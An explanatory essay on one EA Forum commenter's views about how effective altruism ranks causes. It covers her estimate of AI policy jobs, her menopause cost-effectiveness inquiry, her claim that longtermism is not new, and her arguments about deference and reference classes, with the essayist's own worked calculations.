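# Khorton's EA Forum comments on how effective altruism prioritizes and discusses AI risk

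## Who Khorton is on the EA Forum and what the debate was about

Khorton is the user name of a long-standing commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main public discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement concentrated on global poverty in its early years, then turned increasingly toward the risks of artificial intelligence over the following decade or so. Khorton was among the regulars who questioned how the community chose its causes and how it argued for them. Her views on this are scattered through posts that are often only a few sentences long, among many more comments on other subjects.

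### The account

Khorton and Kirsten are names for the same EA Forum account. The profile page with "khorton" in its address displays the name Kirsten. In a comment on the Forum post *Menopause a neglected cause area*, another user credits @Kirsten with some earlier research and links to a page that still has "khorton-s-shortform" in its address. At one count, the profile listed 1,367 comments and 11,756 karma, a score based on other users' votes.

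By late 2019 the Forum's staff trusted her judgment. *EA Forum Prize*, the announcement of the October 2019 winners, lists her among the five people who voted on the month's best posts, as one of two users with "a recent history of strong posts and comments". The EA Forum's *Forum Prize* page describes the prize as a reward for clear, well-researched writing that aimed to inform rather than persuade. The judges were unpaid, according to *EA Forum Prize winners for May July 2021*, which announced the end of the prize. A comment by Kirsten links to a blog post dated 21 November 2023, so she was active for at least about four years.

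Only two of the roughly twenty quick takes (short informal posts) on Kirsten's page relate to AI. One is about AI policy, and the other recommends an interview with the historian Niall Ferguson that touches on AI risk. Elsewhere on the page, she proposes that small groups of donors pool $2,000 each and decide together where to give it, complains that people gain status merely by working at an "EA-aligned" organization, and shares tips against procrastination. In her comments, she defends whistleblowers' anonymity and describes a failed attempt to find out who sat on one organization's board.

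### The terms of the debate

GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, applies the EA method most fully. It compares programs with giving cash to people in poverty. In the November 2023 post that Kirsten quoted, GiveWell's staff wrote that they generally funded programs they believed to be at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. They added that a program only six times as cost-effective might save a life for less than $15,000. A donor who accepts such figures can compare a malaria program with a vaccination program, or with anything else that has a cost-effectiveness estimate.

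EAs use the term "cause area" for a broad problem, such as global health, that people choose to work on or fund. They choose between cause areas partly by neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. They reason that the first money into a field usually funds the best opportunities and later money funds weaker ones, so an extra dollar does more good in a field with little funding.

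Khorton's notes on menopause describe a problem that was less neglected than it first looked. She wrote that a leading British menopause charity had less than £500,000 a year, while 4 million British women were going through menopause. That comes to under 13 pence each. But when she emailed researchers in the field, one replied that research into treatment already had plenty of funding, and that treatment was widely available in countries with a decent healthcare system. The charity's budget was only a small part of the money going to the problem. She eventually decided that menopause wasn't important and neglected enough to compete with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. She also asked how neglected AI policy was, and thought it was less neglected than her readers supposed.

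Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism makes it the overriding one. Take a donor who passes over bednets to pay for research on preventing a dictatorship that could last for centuries, on the grounds that far more people will live in those centuries than are alive today. That donor is reasoning as a longtermist. (Khorton objected when people called the broad idea new.)

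An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The main example here is an AI system that its makers can no longer control, which kills everyone or permanently shuts people out of decisions. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within twenty years can want to prevent it without any theory about distant generations. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a Forum post from about 2023, wrote that many people in AI safety "are simply focused on a near-term existential threat". When *Long termism vs existential risk* asked which idea to present to the general public, one commenter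 favored promoting both and seeing which caught on. The distinction between the two matters for reading Khorton's comments, because an objection to how people argue for the far future is not necessarily an objection to working on AI safety.

### From global poverty to AGI

The movement's first organizations focused mostly on poverty. Giving What We Can, which started in Oxford in 2009, asked its members to give a tenth of their income to charities that fight poverty. These groups added comparisons between charities to ordinary giving, and the comparisons worked best where somebody had measured results.

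In *All of pappubahry's Comments + Replies*, the Forum user pappubahry describes the turn to AI as "a leader-led shift" and recalls that the leaders' interests began to change around 2014. In pappubahry's recollection, a minority of ordinary members had always put AI risk first, most of them from LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. But the view seemed disproportionately common among people at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organizations. Pappubahry is working from memories of Facebook chatter, is unsure of the date, and says they were far away.

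If it is accurate, it connects with Khorton's observation that people in EA "have a history of deferring" to figures like "Will", evidently William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found the movement. Deferring here means adopting a belief because people who seem to know better hold it. When many members do that, a change of mind among leaders can spread with little new scrutiny of the arguments, so the number of people who agree is poor evidence of whether the leaders are right.

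CEA awarded the Forum's $750 first prize for February 2020 to Buck Shlegeris for "My personal cruxes for working on AI safety". Khorton was again one of the five voters, according to *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020*, though that doesn't show how she ranked the post. The award changed little by itself, but it marks a change in what people read on the Forum, where a post about whether and why to work on AI safety was now a model for other writers.

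The philosophical claim grew stronger in the same period. In November 2020 Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had a draft of "The case for strong longtermism" on their websites, and by the end of that year the longtermist side of EA had podcast episodes and a multi-million-dollar fund. Poverty had been seen as one priority among others, but under strong longtermism it comes second. *Against longtermism*, a critical essay from December 2020, raises the fear that by adjusting the numbers, people could use this reasoning to "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever".

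AI safety then outgrew the movement, a change that *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* places at around 2022. One commenter there pointed out that global health and animal welfare existed before EA, while AI safety "grew up inside EA" and could now be expected to form its own ecosystem. Another commenter worried about who would leave. By this commenter's figures, EA spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, well under 1 percent of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide. EAs who care about global health therefore have plenty of other places to go, and some had told the commenter at conferences that they weren't sure EA was for them anymore. A third person asked the organizers of a Boston conference before applying and learned that about 10 percent of attendees would be focused on global health. He found that encouraging,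 but about 5 percent would have made him hesitate.

These are anecdotes. The commenter who raised the worry proposed testing it by checking whether people interested in global health were attending fewer conferences or returning less often.

In March 2025 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization, announced that it would focus more on AGI. By 21 March, people were discussing the decision in threads linked from *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. Earlier steps had changed what leaders believed and what philosophers argued, while this one changed the advice given to people choosing a career, many of whom had not yet settled on a cause. The decision covered only 80,000 Hours' own work and left open what the rest of EA should do.

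MacAskill took up that question later in 2025, in a memo for a meeting of people who coordinate the movement's work. He kept encountering people who saw EA as a legacy movement that could fade away now that AI safety had its own institutions. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill disagreed with both views and argued that EA should take on the mission of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. It should therefore also work on problems that AI safety doesn't usually cover, he wrote, such as the welfare of AI systems or the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power.

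As rough figures, he suggested that perhaps 30 percent or more of the movement's teaching material should cover causes outside AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health, and that about half of its online debate should concern the transition to AGI. He thought about 15 percent of people should work mainly on the newer causes for now, and 30 percent or more eventually. He kept global health on the list and denied that everyone should focus entirely on AI.

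Much of MacAskill's case rests on neglectedness. He wrote that a technical safety researcher could start on something like $1 million a year at some employers, including equity, while hardly any route led people into the newer areas. He conceded a weakness in this case, which is that those areas have few organizations or fellowships that could take people in, and he expected most people to pursue other careers until that changed. He also allowed a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years. Still, his memo moved the debate forward, from how much of EA should go to AI at all to which AI problems the growing safety field would leave unaddressed.

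### What a quick take can show

None of Khorton's quick takes mentions the 80,000 Hours decision or the memo, so nobody should read them as replies to either. The Forum used to call these posts shortform, and *What are your favorite Forum Shortforms?* describes the format as a place for "draft-y, rough ideas". A quick take is good evidence that its author held a view when she wrote it, but much weaker evidence that she held it for long or had an answer ready for the best objection. Replies can also change the author's mind, or prompt her to report that it has changed. Khorton mentioned her verdict on menopause only when somebody asked for an update.

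A few of the takes contain clues to their dates. A link to an estimate of Covid-19 mortality has a time stamp from 18 February 2020. Her remark that job candidates seemed to prefer feedback to payment for work trials links to a Twitter post whose identification number corresponds to 30 January 2022. These are the earliest dates she could have posted the two takes, though she probably posted them soon after. There are no such clues in the takes that matter most to the debate about AI and the far future, which are her take on AI policy, her objection about longtermism's novelty and her reaction to talk of colonizing the galaxy. It is therefore impossible to tell from them which view came first, or whether one led to another.

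### The wave of criticism

In another take, Kirsten wrote that there was a lot of "criticize EA" energy in the air that month, which she thought could be useful and energizing. She was seeing more criticisms than usual, and they were changing more minds. But she was nervous that criticism could "get more traction with less evidence than usual right now", so she was trying to be less critical for the moment and would perhaps save anything important for the new year. Her mention of the new year suggests that she was writing near the end of a year, though it is unclear which one.

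Khorton questioned whether critics' claims had enough support, whereas the common complaint was that the Forum is harsh. JWS (2023), in *JWS's Quick takes*, noted that many people found the Forum anxiety-inducing because of the amount of criticism, and responded with a list of praise. Khorton did not object to the amount, and she asked for the same support from EAs whose claims she might have been expected to like. In one take, she objected to donors who advertise a low cost per ton of carbon saved through "policy change". She wrote that they counted the cost of lobbying for government spending but not the spending itself. In another, she complained that many Forum posts barely engage with the academic literature, and warned that people tend to remember a claim even after someone debunks it.

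The warning about memory helps to explain her restraint, though she didn't ask anyone else to hold back. If a receptive audience remembers a weak criticism, a later correction won't fully undo it, and waiting a few weeks does less harm. But that audience would also have listened to a sound criticism, which might get less attention in January. She gave no example of a poorly supported criticism that had succeeded, so readers can't check her impression of that month.

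## Figures: AI policy jobs and the range of causes

Khorton told other EAs that AI policy was probably less neglected than they thought. She wrote that the UK government had more than 50 AI policy jobs, and that each one it advertised drew 50 to 100 applicants. She also said that Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council was "really excited about funding AI policy research". She thought the field was very important, "but at this point it's also very mainstream".

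She linked to no source for the British figures, and they show less than they seem to because the fifty are jobs, not vacancies. Even if each job attracted 50 to 100 applications, the total of 2,500 to 5,000 would count many people several times. For Canada she linked to the council's page on doctoral fellowships, which is decent evidence that a young researcher could get money to study AI policy, though such a researcher is years away from advising a minister.

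Another user didn't dispute the numbers but questioned what they measured. This user thought most of the applicants had no interest in reducing existential risk, so an EA who got one of the jobs would be among very few people in the world doing government AI policy with that aim. The user admitted to meaning this narrower work when calling "AI policy" neglected, and vaguely blamed the loose wording on "pr". The two were therefore partly arguing about a label, but the label matters because someone who hears that AI policy is neglected may take a job on AI and copyright, believing that any job in the field is short of good people.

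The next commenter agreed that few civil servants were thinking about existential risks from AI, but argued that anyone who expected AGI to take several decades might be happy that hundreds of experts with decades of experience would be there by then, and might not worry about doing the work personally. This was probably Khorton, since the commenter accepts the objector's factual point and then defends Khorton's view. But anyone could post in the thread, so a third person could have written it.

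### One vacancy, 75 applicants

Suppose a department advertises one AI policy job and gets 75 applications, the middle of Khorton's range. The best candidate, Asha, would use the job to get existential risk taken seriously. If she hadn't applied, the runner-up would have got the job. Let *p* be the chance that the runner-up would also attend to existential risk. Asha then adds 1 − *p* officials doing this work on average, because the government would have had an average of *p* without her.

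If 2 of the other 74 applicants share her concern, and the hiring panel neither favors nor avoids such people, *p* is about 3 percent and Asha adds 97 percent of an official. She adds half an official if 37 of them share it, and about 5 percent of one if 70 do. The department received 75 applications in all three cases, so that number alone can't settle the dispute between Khorton and her objector. They disagree about *p*, and neither offered evidence on it.

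The number of applicants does help in estimating how much the best candidate exceeds the runner-up in ordinary ability. If applicants' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected gap between the best and second best of *n* applicants is 100/(*n* + 1) points. With 5 applicants the gap is about 17 points, and with 75 it is 1.3. It would be wider if a few candidates were exceptional. Khorton's figures are therefore a good argument against applying just because the government needs capable people, but they hardly apply to someone who would do something with the job that the runner-up wouldn't.

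By her figures, an applicant with average prospects has a 1 in 75 chance of getting the job, so even at the lowest *p* above, one application yields about 1.3 percent of an official in expectation. The gain also depends on how much time the job allows for existential risk. If Asha can spend only a tenth of her time on it, her 97 percent falls to less than 10 percent. But a runner-up who shares her concern may do similar work elsewhere, so a high *p* is less of a waste than the formula suggests.

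### Whether there are decades to wait

By 2026, it was hard to be confident that AGI was several decades away. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July that AGI could easily take more than a decade. Ord doubted that AI systems improving themselves would set off an intelligence explosion, but even he did not go as far as forecasting several decades. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the same year, describes a catastrophe as plausibly only a few years away.

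The comment about experienced officials was conditional, so shorter timelines don't refute it, but they do mean it should reassure fewer people. Even if AGI is decades away, it isn't clear where hundreds of experts would come from. If Britain keeps 50 AI policy posts and each official stays three years, about 330 people will hold those posts over twenty years, or about 80 over five. But each will leave with only three years' experience, and only 50 will be in post when AGI arrives. To have hundreds of veterans in place, the number of posts would have to grow severalfold early on, and people would have to stay in the field.

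Those veterans would also need experience of the right problem. An official who has spent twenty years on AI in hiring or copyright knows how to get a bill through Parliament, but may never have considered what to do about a system that its makers can't control. The comment seems to assume that attention would shift as the danger came closer. A commenter on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* doubted that such shifts happen by themselves, and wrote that governments' actions on AI had taken a huge effort, much of it by the extended AI safety community. In the same discussion, China was proposed as a test because concern about existential risk has less influence there. China still introduced rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022. Governments will evidently regulate AI without pressure from people worried about extinction, but these rules dealt with harms that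 were already visible.

Recent accounts of government hiring suggest that the field is less crowded than Khorton's queue of applicants implies. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the US government lacked enough AI security specialists to respond to a national security crisis, and that hiring them typically took months when a crisis would allow only days. LawAI also judged that keeping hundreds of these specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, which is a problem for anyone expecting hundreds of experts to be available when needed. The comparison is loose because these are American technical specialists and Khorton was counting British policy jobs.

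In a talk on AI Engineer's website, a speaker described setting up a team with a mandate from Number 10, the British prime minister's office. He said the civil service's standard recruitment process was "optimized for a lot of things, but not necessarily recruiting exceptional technical talent". His team could pay market rates "within reason", and he thought many people would take a pay cut for interesting work. He was partly making a recruitment pitch, but if he is right, a department can receive 75 applications and still find nobody who understands how the newest models work.

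The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, seems to attract different people. Bloom wrote in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that the institute's more senior staff are more likely to be people who could work at a leading AI company and have chosen not to. He offered this as a reason to trust the institute's results. It doesn't prove that his colleagues worry about extinction, but people who turn down an AI company's pay presumably care about the job's purpose. If so, *p* is higher at the institute than in an ordinary department, and the objector's argument is weakest for the jobs that an EA would most want.

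Elsewhere in government the objector's premise has held up better. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* credits Anthropic's model Fable 5 with a brief window of attention but finds policymakers still worried about the wrong risks. The essay argues for advocacy, so its author has a reason to portray officials as unconvinced. GovAI, a research organization with a less combative approach, makes a milder complaint in its *Annual Report 2025* that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what current AI systems can do. On this evidence, Khorton was right that AI policy had gone mainstream, though most of the attention went to other things, as her objector said.

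That could change quickly. In a February 2026 survey cited in the essay, AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. If many EAs respond by applying for the same few posts, they will raise *p* for one another.

### Menopause as a test case

Khorton applied the same standard when she looked into menopause, a cause she liked, starting with the size of the problem. She wrote that about 200 million people were going through menopause, and she expected that number to reach 300 million by 2050. She said 80 percent of them had symptoms such as hot flushes, poor sleep, headaches and low mood. The symptoms normally lasted about five years, though for a tenth of women they could last up to twelve.

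To compare this with malaria, she needed a disability weight, a number between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. She couldn't find one for menopause, so she used the 2004 weight for mild depression, 0.140. She didn't multiply the figures, but 200 million × 0.8 × 0.14 comes to about 22 million healthy years lost every year. This estimate depends heavily on the borrowed weight. Many women with symptoms have nothing worse than occasional hot flushes, and if the true average weight were 0.03, the total would fall below 5 million.

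A large total doesn't show what a donation would achieve, so she emailed four menopause researchers and asked how best to help. Two had replied when she reported back, and both recommended charities they were affiliated with. One suggested the North American Menopause Society, which educates women and health professionals. She thought it reputable but doubted it could beat health programs in poorer countries. The other suggested the International Menopause Society, which had a budget of around £300,000. It translated teaching materials into various languages, sponsored young doctors from poorer countries to attend conferences, and paid for one young doctor a year to do research.

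She was drawn to this second charity because it was established enough to trust but small enough for her money to matter. She also cared about women's health and thought it had historically been neglected. She called the choice "a really tricky decision" because she suspected that translating a training course into Arabic might do less good than buying bednets. She planned to ask next how many health workers had registered for the course and how many had finished it.

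By the GiveWell figures that Kirsten quoted in another comment, a program that meets GiveWell's usual bar saves a life for less than about $9,000. If that life is a child's and lasts another 60 years, each year costs up to $150. A treatment that halves a woman's symptoms for five years gains her 0.35 of a healthy year at the borrowed weight. By this rough calculation, to match bednets the course would have to bring treatment to one more woman for about $50, including the treatment itself. That isn't absurd, but completion figures wouldn't show whether the course achieved it, because a doctor who finishes must then diagnose more women, and those women must be able to get treatment. Khorton herself had doubts about the last step, since hormone replacement therapy isn't cheaply accessible in some countries.

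She attributed her eventual verdict in favor of the Against Malaria Foundation to further information, which she did not specify. Another user was glad to hear that enough people seemed to be working on menopause, but she had not claimed that. She had only judged the Foundation the better option, which could be true even if many women went untreated. A third suggestion, that period pain might be neglected because people dismiss it as natural, got no such investigation.

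### How many causes the money can support

Causes also compete for attention inside the movement. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Khorton was glad that people had identified good charities for donors who particularly wanted to fight the disease, but she didn't think most EAs should focus their giving on it. She was "particularly concerned" that global health charities were getting less attention in the community than usual. She gave no donation figures, so this was an impression. As in her remarks on AI policy, she was asking EAs to notice where everyone else was already looking.

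In another take, Khorton wanted more posts about what would follow for EA if a given assumption were true. As one example, she asked, without answering, whether the movement should expand into new cause areas if it had about $200 billion in assets by 2030 and its funders wanted to give away more than $10 billion a year.

GiveWell's method suggests part of an answer. GiveWell sets its bar so that it can fund every program above it. In the 2023 post that Kirsten quoted, its staff expected to raise the bar from ten times the value of cash to about twelve if donations were weak, and to lower it to about eight if donations grew strongly. More money therefore goes first to weaker programs in fields GiveWell already covers. A new cause gets funding when its best program beats the weakest one still receiving money, so menopause might be funded if the bar fell from ten times the value of cash to six.

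Funders can also wait to spend their money. Khorton explained in the same comment that GiveWell had once held on to some money for a few months while it researched new programs that would meet its bar. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, objected that GiveWell should have lowered its bar to the value of cash transfers and spent the money as soon as possible. A funder with $10 billion a year to give would face the same choice on a much larger scale. The more it believes in undiscovered causes, the more easily it can justify waiting, but people who could have had the money now go without it in the meantime.

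*The case against "EA cause areas"*, a 2021 Forum post, argues for more breadth regardless of budget. Its writer wanted EAs to keep ranking causes but objected to the movement being identified with three or four of them. In the post's main example, a promising cancer researcher feels that her work "is not really EA" because cancer already has plenty of money and talent. Yet she may do more good in cancer research than in pandemic preparedness, where she has no track record. The writer treats neglectedness as a special case of comparative advantage, since being willing to work in an empty field is enough to give someone an advantage, but in a crowded field they need something the others lack.

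The same point is the best argument for the objector in the AI policy thread. An applicant who cares about existential risk brings something rare to a crowded field, just as the post's writer hopes EAs will bring careful measurement of impact to cancer research or LGBT activism. One commenter on the post doubted that skill in measuring impact was so rare. In this commenter's experience with leaders in the environmental movement, large charities already talked about data and cost-effectiveness, and many failed to change anyway because changing an organization is hard.

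A commenter named Aaron gave the fullest reply. He wrote that the movement lacked "convincing arguments that other areas and interventions are worth funding", not a willingness to consider them. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, gave $6.5 million to cancer research in 2017. Its 2021 grants included $7 million to prevent pesticide suicides and $1.5 million for criminal justice reform. Newer charities worked on lead, tobacco taxes and fish welfare. Aaron believed that one compelling Forum post could attract serious interest in a new cause, and he offered topics to anyone who wanted to try.

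The writer accepted nearly all of this but said it missed the point, because the post was a request for EAs to welcome people who worked on unproven causes, not to fund those causes. The writer gave the example of a conference where ten kind people might each ask the cancer researcher whether she had considered pandemics, and she would go home feeling judged though nobody had done anything wrong. Aaron liked the example and proposed that people ask everyone the same questions, such as what led them to their work. The two nearly agreed that people should have a strong argument if they ask for money, but don't need one if they just want company.

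Khorton's menopause inquiry mostly supports Aaron. She brought up an unusual cause, nobody in the thread told her to drop it, and one user encouraged her to turn her notes into a proper post. The evidence went against the cause, but it consisted of two emails and whatever she learned afterward, about as much as one donor can gather in her spare time. If a new cause needs a convincing case before anyone works on it, and only people who work on it can learn enough to make that case, some good causes will never be considered. The 2021 post makes this point when it recommends exploring by doing the work and reporting back.

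The mix of causes within effective altruism depends on what one counts. According to Aaron, five of the ten most popular donation targets in the 2014 EA survey worked on global health and poverty, and the 2019 results looked similar. But large funders gave far more than the survey respondents, with Open Philanthropy alone giving around $200 million a year by 2021. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) described work on AI risk as "a noteworthy but still fairly small portion of the EA portfolio". Career advice was broader than its reputation in 2021, when a commenter counted 23 recommended areas below the top seven on 80,000 Hours' full list, though the organization turned toward AGI in 2025.

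Another commenter on the 2021 post thought the right range of causes depended on what a person wanted from EA. Someone rethinking their career midway could use the movement's methods in almost any field, while someone looking for somewhere to donate, as Khorton had been, was better served by a short list of the best options.

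## History: who decides about the far future

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said on its podcast that the problem with longtermism was that it was a new idea. Kirsten, who was listening, disagreed, though she accepted that a narrow form of longtermism might be new. She had first learned about long-term thinking in a university Native Studies class, as a traditional teaching that the current generation should focus on the well-being of the next seven generations.

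### Seven generations

She didn't say whose teaching it was. The best-known version belongs to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy. According to Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) ‘Longtermism’* (2023), someone there customarily spoke for descendants seven generations away whenever people discussed an important decision.

When another user asked why the number was seven, nobody gave a reason. Resilience explains that a child in the middle of a chain of seven generations could hold the hand of an ancestor at one end and, in old age, the hand of a descendant at the other. The essay calls these relatives a great-great-grandparent and a great-great-grandchild, but that chain would have nine generations, while a chain of seven would run only from a great-grandparent to a great-grandchild.

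Another user replied to Khorton that, even apart from the specifics of strong longtermism, people had only recently combined these ideas: caring about humanity as a whole, looking more than 150 years ahead, accepting a trade-off between present and future welfare, and favoring the future. The user called this just an insight and hadn't looked for a counterexample.

The Haudenosaunee custom meets part of this description. Seven generations of 25 years come to 175 years, slightly past the threshold. The custom also seems to recognize a trade-off, since a spokesperson for descendants would have little to do if their interests never conflicted with those of the living. But having a spokesperson doesn't guarantee that the descendants' interests win, and they were presumably the confederacy's own descendants. Benjamin Franklin came closer in one respect. According to *Response to recent criticisms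 of longtermism*, he left money to American cities on condition that they use it only centuries later. He put the future first with that money, but he left it to a few cities rather than to humanity.

Khorton is right that longtermism in the broad sense isn't new, and the reply is probably right about the full combination. These claims hardly conflict, because she had exempted the narrow form from the start. Almost any idea also becomes new if you add enough conditions. Longtermists have conceded her point. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, which defends the view, states that concern for future generations isn't new. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* notes that MacAskill discusses the Seventh Generation philosophy in his book *What We Owe the Future*.

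The age of the idea affects who might know something useful about it. If a few Oxford philosophers invented it, they are the natural authorities, but if communities have been making decisions on behalf of their descendants for centuries, people outside EA may better know the record of how those decisions turned out.

### Forecasting from earlier groups

Khorton sometimes saw critics argue that when groups of white people had decided the direction of the future, it had gone badly for groups with no part in the decision. EAs usually answered, in her paraphrase, "Don't worry about it, we're altruists." She thought they should take the outside view instead, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. (Talk of colonizing the galaxy made her suspicious too, since it reminded her of empire.)

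Her argument requires someone to collect cases in which a group made decisions for people who had no say, and count how often those people suffered for it. The EAs who hope to shape the far future would be another such group, and unless something sets them apart, they should expect to do harm about as often as the others did. Many missionaries and colonial officials believed they were helping, so the usual answer, that good motives set EAs apart, needs evidence that well-meaning groups did harm less often.

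One user tried to state the critics' argument charitably, as a claim that some group acted badly, EA is sufficiently similar to it, and similar groups are likely to act the same way. This user thought "white people" was far too general a group for that argument, since all kinds of groups had made bad decisions for others. The next comment was a proposal to start from a rate, such as "Group X acts badly in about 80% of examples of Situation Y," with 80% as a placeholder. In another comment, a user who was probably Khorton agreed that even "rich white men" was vague and hoped for a better reference class, the set of similar cases used to make a forecast.

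The critics' argument is stronger when it is about a kind of situation rather than a kind of group. If all kinds of groups harm the people they leave out, then leaving people out may be the cause, and EAs can't rebut the comparison by showing that they differ from colonists.

Suppose twelve wealthy donors plan to write the values that a future AI system will follow, and nobody else gets a vote. A historian gathers 200 earlier cases and sorts them. The numbers are invented.

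| Reference class | Cases | Went badly | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that decided for people who had no say | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Those with charitable aims | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Those whose decisions others could later overturn | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Those with both features | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The donors mean well, so they would choose the second row over the first, but that only lowers their forecast of a bad outcome from 60 to 50 percent. They would gain much more by letting others overturn their decision. The last row has the lowest rate, but it includes only ten cases, one of which turned out badly, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. A narrower class resembles the donors more closely but contains fewer cases.

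A real count would be even harder because disasters leave more records than decisions that went fine, which would push the rates up. The critics also need the rate of bad outcomes for groups that gave everyone affected a say. If 55 percent of those groups' decisions also went badly, exclusion would explain little of the 60 percent. And no group, whether a parliament or twelve donors, can consult people who don't exist yet, although a spokesperson can at least argue on their behalf.

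The historian Niall Ferguson gives a more comforting forecast in an interview Khorton recommended, where he discusses his book *Doom* with the economist Tyler Cowen. In the passage she quoted, he suggests that religion has left even secular people haunted by the end of the world. He thinks an extinction-level event and a "singularity" of superhuman beings are both very unlikely, and wants more attention for the scenarios in between. Khorton said she enjoyed the interview but didn't say whether she agreed with him.

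Ferguson's forecast also depends on his choice of reference class. Every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, but nobody would have survived to record one that came true. Someone who looked instead at what happened to less capable species after humans arrived would be much gloomier. Ferguson calls the extreme scenarios improbable and then says that nobody can attach probabilities to them, so he is offering a historian's instinct rather than the "proper forecasting" Khorton had asked for.

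### Wider input and the cost of checking

In her list of assumptions worth exploring, Khorton asked, without claiming it was true, what would follow for far-future work if input from many kinds of people gave "robustly better outcomes" in representing humanity's values.

*Doing EA Better*, a long 2023 post by about ten anonymous contributors, makes a similar argument. The contributors cite research on collective intelligence and write that groups solve problems better when their members differ in background and feel able to speak up. They describe EA as homogeneous and hierarchical, and doubt that one person trying to keep many moral views in mind can replace people who hold them.

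But their main argument is about accuracy, while Khorton's question was about values. A varied panel might estimate pandemic risk accurately and still include nobody from the countries that would suffer most. If her assumption is true, far-future projects should pay for consultation early and avoid decisions that later participants can't undo. People who expect AGI soon think there isn't time for this.

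Wider input also helps less if nobody checks what people contribute. Khorton complained about Forum posts that neglect the academic literature, and asked who should "pay the cost of Googling studies". A reader who notices a gap can object from memory and risk being wrong, or do the search that the post's writer skipped. She worried that debunked claims stick in the memory, which is a reason to doubt the common view that an imperfect post is better than none. She tentatively suggested asking, "Have you looked at the literature on X?" This returns the work to the writer, but leaves the claim unchallenged until they answer.

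She did some of this checking herself in the discussion of 80,000 Hours' *Launching a new resource* (2021), which announced ten podcast episodes introducing effective altruism. The first episode reported that 22 percent of people in a 2019 survey thought global poverty should be a top priority. Khorton linked to the survey and pointed out that 22 percent had called it *the* top priority, while about 62 percent placed it at or near the top. Neil Dullaghan, who had written up the results, then explained that respondents could give several causes the highest rating, so the 22 percent had not all put poverty above every other cause. Only 5.5 percent had given that rating to poverty alone, but 32 percent chose poverty when they had to pick one of five causes.

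### Deferring to specialists

Few readers will check that much, so most of them defer. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes deferring to people who know better from going along with a view because a formal or social expectation requires it. The first lets people use knowledge they haven't had time to acquire, and the second helps a group coordinate. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) connects EA's habit of deferring with GiveWell, since a typical donor does well to trust a full-time team of charity researchers. But Joey often met highly involved EAs who also deferred on their choice of cause or career without looking into it.

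The podcast series led to an argument about such choices. The series leaned toward longtermism and had no episode devoted to global development or animal welfare. Ryan Carey defended this emphasis, arguing that a movement for doing the most good should put reason and expertise ahead of its members' votes. He later named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the philosophers MacAskill and Greaves among the leading experts. Carey had once complained publicly about the longtermist focus himself, but the arguments changed his mind.

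Khorton asked Carey which "experts" he wanted people to defer to. The people she found most convincing on the philosophy of giving, such as MacAskill and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had spoken in favor of worldview diversification, or dividing resources among several plausible moral outlooks. Deferring to them would therefore support a more varied introduction. Carey later told another critic that he trusted experts to pick the top causes, but not to decide how to present them. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't refute her point, because diversification is a view about which causes to fund.

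She had raised a similar concern a year earlier. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (Todd, 2020) compared the priorities of people invited to a forum for EA leaders with those of the most engaged respondents to a wider survey. The leaders would have given longtermist causes 54 percent of the movement's resources, and 48 percent of the engaged respondents named a longtermist cause as their top priority. Khorton praised the analysis but thought its ending implied that longtermism should get nearly all of EA's focus "rather than about half". Todd replied that he hadn't meant that. None of her known comments on deference singles out leaders who focus on AI.

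The word "leaders" had already drawn criticism. *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* reported 33 people's answers in 2019. In the comments, CEA's director wrote that the title wrongly invited readers to move toward the respondents' priorities. He thought they were more accurately described as people CEA staff had found it useful to bring together, and he admitted that CEA had pushed longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways".

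Agreement between leaders and engaged members can also arise without anyone being persuaded. Denise Melchin pointed out in reply to Todd that people who didn't share the longtermist outlook might have left. If 30 of the 60 non-longtermists leave a group of 100, the longtermist share rises from 40 to 57 percent though nobody has changed their mind. Melchin added that she might look like a convert, but she was fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. Jonas Vollmer, however, knew many more people who had adopted longtermism than people who had left over it, and survey data showed many respondents switching to longtermist causes.

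In the podcast discussion, Melchin questioned whether specialists in global priorities research were experts. She would gladly defer to an electrician, who knows vastly more about wiring than she does, but she thought the field was too young for its specialists to know that much more than other committed EAs.

The specialists also learned from one another, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. In a standard model, *n* experts whose errors have correlation *r* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. Five experts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts.

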